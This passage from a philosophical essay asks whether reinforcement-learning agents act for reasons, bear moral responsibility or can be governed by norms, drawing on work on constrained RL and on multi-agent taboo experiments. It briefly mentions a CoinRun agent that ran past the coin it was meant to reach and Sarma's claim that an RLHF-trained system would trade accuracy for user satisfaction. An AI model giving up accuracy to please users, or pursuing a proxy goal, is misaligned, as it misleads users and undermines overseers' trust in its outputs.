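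Daw and colleagues also treat model-free and model-based learning as two ends of a spectrum. A robot could store how often each turn has ended in each kind of delivery and multiply this by what the delivery is worth now. It would stop turning left as soon as the parcel became worthless. But if the managers swapped the two destinations, it would have to make new trips to update its records. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore shows that an agent keeps some record of the outcome separate from its worth, but not that the agent plans.

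### Whether searching ahead is acting for a reason

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model can also do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

The model-based robot represents the fact that turning left will get the parcel delivered. Given its goal, that fact counts in favour of turning left. The robot turns left based on this representation and the delivery's value, and it would turn right if either changed. It therefore acts on a fact that favours its action, which is what acting for a reason seems to require.

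The phrase "given its goal" limits the conclusion. If the parcel contains stolen goods, the robot may have no normative reason to deliver it. Butlin's argument is about motivating reasons, and the robot could still have one, as Othello did. A car's route planner also acts on a map, but it fails Butlin's earlier requirement that agents must learn.

Leonard Dung objects in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that Butlin has shown only that such systems control their behaviour according to its expected outcomes. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain may predict the results of possible movements using representations that she cannot experience or reflect on. If predicting and evaluating outcomes were enough, these calculations might count as her acting for a reason. Dung concludes that reasons must involve states of the agent as a whole, such as beliefs.

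Dung does not require these beliefs to be like human ones. He adopts a test from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, which requires that an agent's information be separable from its motivation, combine with other information and other motives, have some internal structure, and change in response to evidence. He thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might pass. The rats in the 1981 experiment did well on the first requirement, because what they had learned about the lever could serve one motive before the illness and another after it.

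Even so, a belief might influence an agent without being the agent's own reason for acting. Dung says that in people, owning a reason often involves being able to reflect on it and approve or reject it. He proposes that having beliefs and this ability is enough for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether less would be enough.

### The claim that habits are enough

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency so that an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By this definition, a robot with only a table of values would not be an agent, let alone act for reasons. By contrast, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent without any model can have intentions.

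Ashton and Franklin rely on a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that the action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. They add that we call many actions intentional even though people do them quickly and without deliberating. A driver who brakes at a red light intends to stop, even if she is thinking about something else.

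The weak point is the belief that turning left might get a parcel delivered. It is hard to see how the robot has this belief when its entry of 0.9 could equally well have come from delivering letters. Dretske could reply that a learned link between a state and a movement can amount to a belief and a desire. But that would imply that the overtrained rat also presses because it wants the food, even though it would refuse the food.

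Human habits differ from the robot's in how they began. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional without a conscious intention at the time, provided the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The driver once learned to brake in order to stop. Adams's overtrained rats probably also began by pressing for the food, since the rats with less training did so. The robot made its first left turn at random and never aimed at the delivery, so its habit did not begin as an action done for a reason.

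Ashton and Franklin have a practical motive for a broad notion of intention. Some legal wrongs, such as deception, depend on what the actor intended, and the relevant laws would be hard to enforce against an algorithm if nobody could attribute intentions to it. A court may have good grounds to adopt a thin definition for this purpose, but that would not settle whether the algorithm acts in light of any reason.

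### Responding to a reason as a reason

For McDowell, even a robot that searches ahead would not respond to reasons *as* reasons, which he thinks a rational agent must do. In *Having the World in View* (2009), he accepts that an animal fleeing from danger responds to something that is a reason to flee. But a rational agent, he holds, can step back from an inclination to flee, ask whether the danger justifies fleeing, and decide accordingly.

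The rats that stopped pressing did so because the food had become disgusting, but nothing suggests that they asked whether this was a good reason to stop. The model-based robot likewise recalculates when the parcel becomes worthless, without considering whether a parcel's worth should determine where it goes.

In "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), Susan Hurley argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that do not extend to other contexts. For the reasons to be the animal's own, the animal must be able to make mistakes, and it must be able to pursue one end by different means or use one means for different ends. It need not be able to apply what it knows to any subject, as someone with a language can.

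Experiments by the psychologist Sarah Boysen illustrate how a reason can be tied to a context. Chimpanzees had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish they pointed to went to another chimpanzee. They kept pointing to the fuller dish and so kept losing it. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which the chimpanzees had already learned, they pointed to the smaller number and got the larger amount. They could act on the fact that pointing to less brings more, but only when they weren't looking at sweets.

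The model-based robot meets some of Hurley's conditions. It can use its map to reach the bay or to avoid it, and it can take another corridor if the usual one is blocked. Its map covers only one building and a few kinds of delivery, but on her view this narrow range does not disqualify the robot. It is harder to say whether the robot can make mistakes of its own, because that depends on the arguments about functions and learning history.

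McDowell allows that animals respond to things that are reasons, so he and Hurley disagree less than it may seem. They disagree about whether a reason belongs to an agent that can't question it. McDowell's requirement that the agent be able to question its reasons explains why we hold adults answerable for their reasons in a way that we don't hold animals. It gives less support to the claim that an animal's expectation of water plays no part in its point of view.

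Requiring an agent to step back and assess its reasons also threatens a regress. If the agent steps back for a reason, it seems that it must first step back and assess that reason too. The philosopher Peter Railton counts a regress of this kind among four problems that any account of acting for a reason must solve (Hochstetter and Wong 2017, *Affective Control of Action*). The second is to explain how people can respond to reasons without deliberating, as when a speaker senses that a joke has offended someone and changes her tone. The third is to distinguish a person's real reason from one she makes up afterwards, and the fourth is to distinguish an action from a movement that her reasons caused in the wrong way. Donald Davidson illustrates the fourth with a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip.

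Railton's solution is that the affective system, the brain's network for emotion and reward, continually builds and evaluates models of situations, actions and outcomes. Nobody has to decide to start this process, so it doesn't need a further reason, and deliberation builds on it. Haas defends the related view that minds assess how good or bad things are as well as registering how they are.

If this is right, an agent could take a consideration to favour an action without having a belief about reasons. The rat would anticipate the pellet as something bad, as well as predicting it. This would distinguish the rat from Quinn's man, who turns on radios without seeing anything good in doing so, but the rat would still not be stepping back in McDowell's sense.

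Hochstetter and Wong doubt that the affective system can do all this. Selecting and controlling movements also involves the motor system and the brain's executive structures, so evaluation can be at most part of the solution. They add that emotions can affect behaviour without evaluations directing action. A frightened animal, for example, may freeze, with stiff muscles and a slower heart, while its attention sharpens. They also note that Railton's four problems presuppose that an action is a bodily movement caused by mental states. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, who treat acting as a form of practical reasoning, would probably reject all four problems.

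### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian's condition on inference resembles McDowell's condition on reasons. In "What Is Inference?" (2014), he holds that a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion because of this. Without this condition, he argues, inference would be no different from one thought causing another. For example, a man who thinks of his dentist whenever he hears a drill has not inferred anything about his dentist.

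On Boghossian's view, the rats reason from the thoughts that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting to the conclusion that there is no point in pressing only if they take the first two thoughts to support the third. The model-based robot combines its map with the worth of a delivery by multiplying and comparing numbers, and it isn't obvious that the robot takes one thing to support another in any part of this calculation.

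But the condition is hard to state without starting a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker seems to need that belief as an additional premise, and must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion. To avoid this, Boghossian is prepared to treat following a rule of inference as basic, with no explanation in simpler terms. That stops the regress but makes it hard to show that an animal or a machine is *not* following such a rule.

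Erik Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, rejects Boghossian's condition that a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion. Boghossian's argument implies that inference requires language. Nelson replies that "taking" states don't explain why an inference can be correct or incorrect, or distinguish inferences from other transitions between thoughts, as Boghossian wants them to. He proposes an account based on Brandom's externalist view of responsibility, on which a thinker can be responsible for a belief without being able to cite her grounds for it. On this account, an animal could make an inference without having any thought about what supports its conclusion.

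Nelson also argues that animals without language can have concepts. He cites crows and amazon parrots that match a card showing two identical shapes with another card showing two identical shapes, even when the shapes on the second card are new. The bird has to respond to the relation between the shapes, not to any particular shape. Nelson takes this to show a grasp of sameness and difference, which is much more than Brandom's parrot shows by squawking "That's red".

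Nelson's most ambitious claim is about pant grunts, the calls by which a chimpanzee signals submission to one of higher rank. He argues that a chimpanzee that grunts, or fails to, takes on a commitment about its place in the group, because others can draw further conclusions from the call and hold the caller to it. Brandom thinks only assertions in a language can create such commitments. The comparison between grunts and assertions is stronger for commitment than for justification, since a senior chimpanzee can punish a missing grunt but can hardly ask the offender to defend it. The argument also would not transfer easily to a robot that learns alone, because Nelson drops Brandom's requirement of language but keeps the requirement of a social practice, and such a robot has nobody to hold it to a commitment.

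## Whether an agent trained on a fixed reward can answer to norms

If the reward itself keeps the robot from answering to norms, companions who could hold it to its commitments would not help. Chandra Sripada and Radha Sarma both argued in 2026 that the reward is the obstacle. Sripada argues that a reward learner cannot revise its ultimate aims, and Sarma argues that an agent trained on a single number will break any limit for enough reward.

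### A reward the agent cannot revise

In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (*Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, UMass Amherst, 2026), Sripada asks whether a reinforcement learner can be morally responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it. He imagines an agent whose reward function gives more reward for cheese than for grapes. The agent might still end up with grapes if it slips or is wrong about where a path leads. But if it forecasts reward accurately and makes no errors, it will take the path to the cheese, so it cannot choose grapes *knowingly and competently*. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes cannot knowingly and competently choose good ones.

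A Q-learning agent also cannot change its reward function by learning. The Q-learning rule updates the table in response to the reward received, r, but does not change the program that returns r. Sripada thinks this holds throughout machine learning, because a learning algorithm needs an objective as its criterion of success and adjusts everything else to meet it. He concludes that, intuitively, an agent with a bad reward function is not responsible for the bad things it does.

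The argument assumes neither determinism nor Galen Strawson's premise that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for the preferences behind it. But its last step relies on an intuition that not everyone will share. To some people, an agent that does harm knowingly and skilfully, because it wants harm most, looks like a perfect candidate for blame.

Sripada allows that people acquire many of the things they find rewarding. A boy may come to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he enjoys watching athletes and being with his father and friends. But Sripada says the basis on which such attachments form is fixed in advance.

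### Attempts to free the agent

Sripada considers several ways to escape the argument. A more complex agent in a larger world could deliberate and plan, but its plans would still serve the same reward. Randomness doesn't help either, because an agent that takes the recommended action only nine times out of ten is just harder to predict.

Engineers could instead add a higher-order reward function that selects among ordinary ones. Suppose it gives the delivery robot points for avoiding complaints. The robot could then learn to replace a reward for speed with a reward for care, but only because care reduces complaints. It could not learn to replace the reward for avoiding complaints. A third level could make that reward replaceable, but the reward at the third level would then be fixed.

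A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing "whatever morality requires". Such an agent might start with the principle of deceiving others when it benefits from doing so, realize that it could not rationally will that everyone follow this principle, and give it up. Sripada replies that an agent rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require could carry out the same test and understand the result, but the result would not motivate it.

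This reply shows that moral argument can't influence the selfish agent, but it doesn't show the same of the moral agent, which changes its principles when it finds an objection to them. That is much of what McDowell asks of a rational agent, and the moral agent does it *because* its reward is fixed on morality. In practice, nobody can write a program that scores actions by what morality requires. RLHF replaces that score with a prediction of what human raters would prefer.

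The last way to avoid the problem is to compare reinforcement learning with Bayesian learning, in which people start with degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. Two people with very different beliefs will come to nearly agree if they see enough evidence, provided neither was completely certain at the start. Perhaps enough experience would also lead agents with different rewards to the same correct aims.

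Sripada answers that this matches up the wrong parts. Degrees of belief change with experience, so they correspond to the agent's policy. The reward corresponds to the standard of accuracy, such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Evidence can move her from 0.7 to 0.9, but it doesn't change the scoring rule.

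Another speaker at the symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026), would match the parts differently. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, he proposes that reward signals in people are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before tasting it. On this view, a person can treat a pleasant signal as misleading, as she might an optical illusion, so she has a standard by which her own rewards can be wrong.

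That makes her much more able to question her inclinations than Sripada's agent. But de Font-Reaulx holds that the quantity she tries to track never changes, so Sripada could restate his argument in terms of that quantity. If the signals are systematically misleading, for instance because they track sugar when basic value depends on healthy eating, learning may not lead her to the right values.

### From responsibility to reasons

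An agent can have a reason for what it does without being responsible for it. We don't blame a toddler for grabbing a toy, but she may well grab it because she wants to play. Sripada's agent turns left because the cheese is on the left, and his argument doesn't rule that out as its motivating reason.

To conclude that an agent has no reasons if it can't question its final aims, someone would have to add the premise that having reasons requires this ability. Followers of David Hume reject this premise because they think that reasons depend on what an agent already wants, and that people can't justify their most basic wants either. Without the premise, the argument supports a narrower conclusion about normative reasons. The selfish agent may know that a lie will ruin somebody, and this fact counts against lying, but it can't motivate the agent unless it affects the agent's interests. So the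 agent can have motivating reasons but be unable to respond to some normative reasons.

Sripada's argument also depends on the word "competently", which here means without mistakes, where a mistake is a failure to do what earns the most reward. If the robot trained to deliver to the canteen took a parcel to the customer instead, that would count as incompetence. This definition assumes that the reward function sets the agent's own standard, contrary to the many-patterns argument. But training on a fixed reward doesn't guarantee an agent with a fixed aim, and the definition leaves out agents like the one in CoinRun, which learned to run skilfully past the coin it was meant to be rewarded for reaching.

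### Limits that nothing can buy

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that norms cannot govern any system that is purely an optimiser. Sarma sets two conditions for being governed by norms. *Incommensurability* means that the agent treats some limits as prohibitions and doesn't weigh them against other goods on a common scale. *Apophatic responsiveness* is the ability to stop when such a limit is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

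Sarma illustrates the second condition with an aircraft whose instruments contradict one another in a storm. The autopilot keeps optimising on readings that no longer make sense. A human pilot stops because continuing is impermissible, without first calculating that stopping scores higher.

Sarma adds that the pilot's alarm can't be reasoning. If it were, it would depend on the capacities it was supposed to check and would need a second alarm to check it, and so on. It must interrupt directly, as pain makes a person pull a hand off a hot stove.

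In RLHF, a reward model compresses accuracy, politeness and safety into one score. Sarma argues that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A system that always produces its highest-scoring output has no way to halt and can only move on to the next-best option.

Suppose the engineers subtract a penalty from the delivery robot's reward for each collision. Before any penalty, a fast route gives the robot 0.2 more reward than a slow one, but it has a 0.001 probability of a collision, while the slow route has no risk. To choose between them, the robot compares the 0.2 gain with the penalty multiplied by 0.001.

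| Gain from the fast route | Risk of collision | Penalty | Expected penalty | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | Fast |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.3 | Slow |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | 300 | 0.15 | Fast |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.3 | Fast |

The robot avoids the fast route if the penalty is 300 but takes it if the penalty is only 100. Even with a penalty of 300, it will take the fast route if the risk halves or the gain doubles. An infinite penalty would also fail. If even the slow route had a one-in-a-billion risk, every route would have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

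### Penalties and constraints

Engineers can also state the limit separately. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for any non-negotiable requirement. The robot's task is then to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average risk of collision at or below, say, 0.0005 per trip. Always taking the fast route breaks this limit whether it gains 0.2 or 2,000. Ramirez and colleagues add that a stated limit makes engineers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

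The two approaches can also lead to different behaviour. Under the limit, the robot does best by taking the fast route on half its trips, which gives an average risk of exactly 0.0005 and an average gain of 0.1. No fixed penalty makes it prefer this. With a penalty below 200 it always takes the fast route, above 200 it never does, and at exactly 200 it is indifferent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy that respects the constraints.

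Ramirez and colleagues find the same failure in a problem with one variable. The task is to minimise cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is π/6. But minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* gives π/2, which breaks the limit, for every penalty weight *c* from 0 up to 1. For every *c* above 1, it gives 0, which is needlessly cautious.

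A common way to train under a constraint is to use a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a penalty that changes during training. After each step the training procedure updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(risk − limit))

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 20,000 and the robot takes the fast route whenever the two routes tie. Each fast trip exceeds the limit by 0.0005, so it raises λ by 10, and each slow trip lowers λ by 10. The robot takes the fast route on its first twenty trips, which brings λ to 200, and then once more, which brings λ to 210. The next trip is slow, and from then on the robot alternates between the routes, taking the fast one half the time.

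At every step, the robot still learns as if λ were an ordinary penalty, and λ settles around 200, which is the gain of 0.2 divided by the risk of 0.001. But if the gain doubled to 0.4, λ would climb to around 400 and the robot would again take the fast route half the time. A larger gain can outweigh a fixed penalty, whereas λ keeps rising until the robot is back within the limit. Sarma is right that each step of training needs a single number, but it doesn't follow that the robot would exceed the limit for a large enough gain.

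The robot in this example also broke the limit during its first twenty trips. If the engineers froze λ at 200, it would always take the fast route and break the limit again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this second problem by making the multipliers part of the agent's state and continuing to update them while it acts.

Penalties also work better when the agent's state includes more information. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the costs so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds its budget. With large enough penalties, the resulting policies stay within the constraints. If a robot's state includes how much fuel it has used, it can learn to stay within its allowance, which it can't do reliably without that information.

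Sarma would not count any of this as being governed by a norm, because engineers set the limit. The limit is also on a rate, permitting an average of one collision in 2,000 trips, whereas a driver who accepts that she mustn't run people over is not aiming at a rate. Yet she drives knowing that it carries some risk. If a norm about danger had to exclude every risk, she couldn't follow it either.

The same point applies to *lexicographic* ordering, in which the robot compares routes by risk first and uses speed only to break ties. Sarma objects that such a system needs a threshold at which it stops improving on the first goal, and that the first goal becomes tradeable there. Suppose the robot treats risks as equal when they differ by less than 0.0001. It will then accept a tiny extra risk for a slightly faster trip, but it won't accept an extra risk of 0.001, however much faster the trip would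 be. The threshold makes the prohibition less than absolute, but it doesn't set an exchange rate between speed and safety.

### Training on a number and acting on one

Sarma's argument applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state. A trained language model is probably not one of them. When a user sends it a message, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token without using the reward model. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, nothing has checked whether that token leads to the highest reward. *Reward Function Design* explains that systems with an actor and a critic also generally evaluate their plans with what the critic has learned, not with the real reward function.

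Sarma makes a similar point in defence of human beings. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but the mechanisms it produced carry out adaptations by their own logic and don't calculate reproductive success. Some of them let people override an impulse. The same is true of a frozen policy. Sarma holds that a trained refusal is by definition a weighted component of the reward function, but the refusal is a disposition of the network and would remain if engineers deleted the reward function. If selection by a single measure could never produce limits that an agent won't trade away, natural selection could not have produced any in us.

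The defence works less well for the delivery robot, which does choose actions by predicting reward, with or without a model. Awkwardly, the model-based robot, which more plausibly acts in light of a fact, is also closer to the pure maximiser Sarma describes.

A scalar reward can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks categorical. Suppose the robot fell and received a large penalty whenever it entered the stairwell in training, so its table now has a very low entry for that move. If somebody leaves a parcel worth 1,000 at the foot of the stairs, a robot with a frozen table will still stay out, because the entry doesn't depend on what is down there now. A model-based robot would redo the calculation and might go.

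*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) uses the contrast between model-free and model-based learning to explain human morality. Model-free learning might explain why people judge some acts wrong regardless of the good they would do, though *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) questions whether it does. Either way, an aversion is not the same as a moral judgement, since a man who was once ill after eating oysters may refuse them no matter what he is offered, without thinking it wrong to eat them.

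The robot's refusal is also rigid in a way that good norm-following isn't. If the managers replaced the stairs with a gentle ramp but the robot's sensors still reported "stairwell", it would keep staying out, much as Adams's overtrained rats went on pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Someone who avoided the stairs because they were dangerous would see that the reason no longer applied.

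Sarma's alarm doesn't provide this understanding either. A fuse cuts the current when it gets too high, without comparing expected rewards, but a fuse doesn't follow norms. Sarma requires the alarm to respond to a *normative* mismatch, but a system that can detect one already has the sensitivity to norms that the alarm was supposed to help explain.

### If people are reward learners too

Sripada has argued elsewhere that human decisions rely on a common currency of value. In the talk he says that whether we are reinforcement learners is an open empirical question, and he accepts that if we are, we are not truly responsible for what we do. He can therefore accept what his view implies about humans, even if it is unwelcome.

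The human case is more of a problem for Sarma. If people weigh everything in one currency, Sarma's first condition implies that norms don't govern people either. Sarma denies that people weigh everything this way, and points to the brain's ability to override reward signals. A defender of the common currency could reply that the brain also compares values when it decides to override an impulse. Anyone who is confident that people answer to norms must reject either the common currency or the claim that it excludes norms.

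People also differ from the delivery robot in that they generate their own reward signals, as *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out. It is therefore less obvious that a person's reward constrains her from outside.

### Values in the way options are divided

Sripada assumes that an agent's ultimate values are all in its reward function. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's ultimate values are in the *state space*, which is how an agent divides up the situations and options it considers. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters, but she still asks herself "Meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because she still partly values what she has disavowed.

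Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, wants to help birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows a visible coating protects birds much better. If values were only in the reward, Hamza would fully care about birds and merely be planning badly. Aronowitz says if he regularly ignores the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them.

An opponent could say that the division merely reflects the reward. Aronowitz accepts this for some designed agents. If engineers want a robot to escape from hedge mazes, they can work out which description of a maze leads to the best plans, allowing for the computation those plans require. They choose the division to suit the goal, since a robot that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their height.

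The ways people divide what they see into events have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when somebody changed direction, which is a point where French tends to use a new verb and German does not. Such habits persist in memory and don't change every time a person wants something different.

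This suggests a way for values to change that Sripada doesn't consider. In Aronowitz's example, Zaid has no interest in birds, but he often makes plans with his brother, a bird expert, and gradually picks up his brother's way of categorizing the world. Aronowitz argues that Zaid now has some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for his values to fit together. She is willing to call such a change learning, though she isn't sure everyone will share her verdict on Zaid. Sripada could reply that Zaid will change only if something in his existing rewards makes coherence, or his brother's company, attractive to him.

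The delivery robot is like the maze-walker because its engineers chose its list of states to suit its task. A language model is a less clear case because it learns many of its distinctions from human writing before anyone rewards it. Zaid learned his distinctions by making plans with another person, and a robot that trains alone has nobody to learn them from.

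## Norms among agents that reward and punish one another

Companions could teach a robot new distinctions and object when it makes a mistake. Members of a community without language can't object in words, but they can punish one another. On one view, such punishment is enough to create norms. If so, a group of reinforcement learners might have norms without anyone giving or asking for a reason.

### Treating conduct as wrong by punishing it

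In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom discusses the view that to treat an action as incorrect is to be disposed to punish it. He imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they carry a leaf from a certain tree. They have no words for the rule, but they beat anyone who goes in without a leaf. Unlike the view that a norm is just a regularity in behaviour, this view distinguishes incorrect actions from unusual ones. If someone carrying a leaf walked into the hut backwards, that would be unusual but not incorrect, because the others wouldn't beat him for it.

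Brandom thinks dispositions to punish are not enough, for two reasons. First, they are regularities too, so the many-patterns argument applies to them as it does to any other behaviour. Second, people can punish the wrong person. Suppose a villager with poor eyesight beats a woman who was carrying a leaf. If acting incorrectly is the same as doing what somebody punishes, she acted incorrectly. A defender can reply that only the community's general pattern of punishment counts. But then, if the villagers regularly fail to see leaves in people's left hands, carrying a leaf in the left hand becomes incorrect, and the villagers can never discover that they have been beating innocent people.

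Brandom says that a person who breaks a commitment gives others the *right* to punish. As Nelson explains, others can judge whether the punishment is appropriate, and can punish the punisher. If those judgements were just further dispositions to punish, each new layer would add only another regularity in behaviour. Even then, a second layer would make a practical difference, because a group that has one can correct a mistaken punishment. Researchers call informal rules about how to enforce norms *metanorms*. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms vary substantially across societies, which suggests that people can learn them.

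Brandom distinguishes two kinds of sanction. A beating harms the offender whether or not anyone has a concept of what is allowed. But a village could instead bar him from its weekly festival, which changes what he is entitled to do. This sanction works only if the villagers treat his attendance as a further wrong. A reward function can easily represent a beating as a negative number, but it is much harder to see how it could represent the loss of an entitlement, as opposed to the harm that may follow from that loss.

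### A taboo on a harmless berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how reward-trained agents learn to enforce and obey taboos. Each population had twelve agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them at a time gathered berries in a simulated world. Eating a berry normally earned 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and an agent that ate one earned only 1 point per berry starting 100 time steps later. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, which made it hard to learn that the pink one had caused the drop.

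The agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. If an agent ate a taboo berry, it changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see its own mark. The mark made it profitable to hit that agent:

| Target of the beam | Points for the agent that fires | Points for the target | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

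Some populations had no taboos, others had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and others had that taboo plus one on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule". Agents without taboos did not learn to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo did, because punishment by the beam came much sooner than the poison's effects. Surprisingly, in the middle of training, populations with both taboos earned more in total than populations with only the useful one, even after counting the rewards lost to punishment. The difference was statistically significant in three of the ten periods into which the researchers divided the training, and in two after they corrected for ten comparisons.

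Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skills whatever it has eaten, so a second taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn enforcement. Better enforcement then makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), also reports that some populations with one taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents, while populations with two did not.

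The experiment produced *third-party enforcement*, in which an agent punishes an offence that did it no harm. But the enforcers were more like bounty hunters than people who resent an offence, because the researchers had decided in advance which berries were taboo and gave 15 points for each successful punishment. They compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where juries declared offenders outlaws and citizens could then take an outlaw's property without repercussions. However, outlawry removes a person's right to be left alone, while the mark in the simulation changes only the reward for hitting somebody.

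Agents that had trained with a taboo also learned to avoid the taboo berry when nobody was there to enforce the taboo. The researchers tested this by freezing agents at various stages of training and putting each one alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps. The result doesn't show that the agents would respect the taboo if they could tell that nobody would ever punish them. In training, each agent saw only the area around it, so it could still be punished soon after eating a taboo berry with nobody in view.

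An unmarked agent gains 4 points if it breaks the taboo by eating the harmless berry, and loses 35 if another agent then hits it. Eating the berry therefore raises its expected score if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. If all punishment stopped and the agents kept learning, they would have an incentive to start eating the berry again.

No agent in the simulation punishes another for punishing wrongly. An agent loses 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent, and Köster and colleagues suggest that this could stand for a second layer of punishment that they did not model. The penalty discourages misplaced punishment, but it comes from the environment, not from another agent's objection. The agents also have no way to question the taboo itself, and only the researchers could call a rule silly. By contrast, Fossen argues that participants in a practice of Brandom's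 kind can criticise it as *farcical*, meaning that people only act as if its commitments were genuine.

### Agents that learn what to punish

In the experiments in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the group's own behaviour determines what counts as an offence. In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so agents earn more if they all plant the same colour. But half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and each has an incentive to eat rather than plant. In a second game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples will grow.

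An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see who has been working. Agents can zap one another. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and if it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points.

Every agent receives a record of each zap in the group and each time one agent could have zapped another but did not. It uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. The agent then gets a bonus for a zap that agrees with the prediction and a penalty, normally twice as large, for one that doesn't.

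Vinitsky and colleagues come close to implementing the punishment account of norms in a program. They write that nothing their agents do has any "objective normative status", and that an act is a transgression only if the group has previously punished similar acts.

Groups of these agents coordinated better than groups that trained without the bonus and penalty. In the berry game, one colour took up more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more reward even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the researchers conclude that the agents were using zaps differently. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If the agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't work, the classifiers learn to classify that pattern as approved,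 which helps to preserve it.

Agents also zap for selfish reasons, such as getting rid of a rival for a berry, and these zaps are recorded as disapproval too. The classifier trains on selfish attacks and punishments in the same way, although a person can tell them apart.

An individual agent can still punish wrongly by a standard the group sets, which was not possible with the berry taboos. Its own reward function penalises the mistake, without any other agent objecting. Other agents would also struggle to identify the offender, since an agent's colour shows what it planted and not whom it zapped. The group as a whole can't be wrong, because its past zaps define what counts as an offence. The results also come from whole groups, so they don't show whether an agent would conform on its own.

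The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps because, when learning continued in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why, but one possibility is that once agents stopped committing an offence, the classifiers had no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as one. People don't usually have this problem, since they can keep a rule against cannibalism in force even if nobody has broken it for centuries.

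### Conformity without punishment

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) removes punishment. Its agents infer rules from how others behave and comply with them while pursuing their own goals. They quickly learned norms from experienced agents, sustained them as the population changed, and converged on shared norms even when they started with none. Because the agents conform without enforcement, there is no wrong punishment to correct. The paper covers how agents learn what a norm requires but leaves open what would motivate them to comply.

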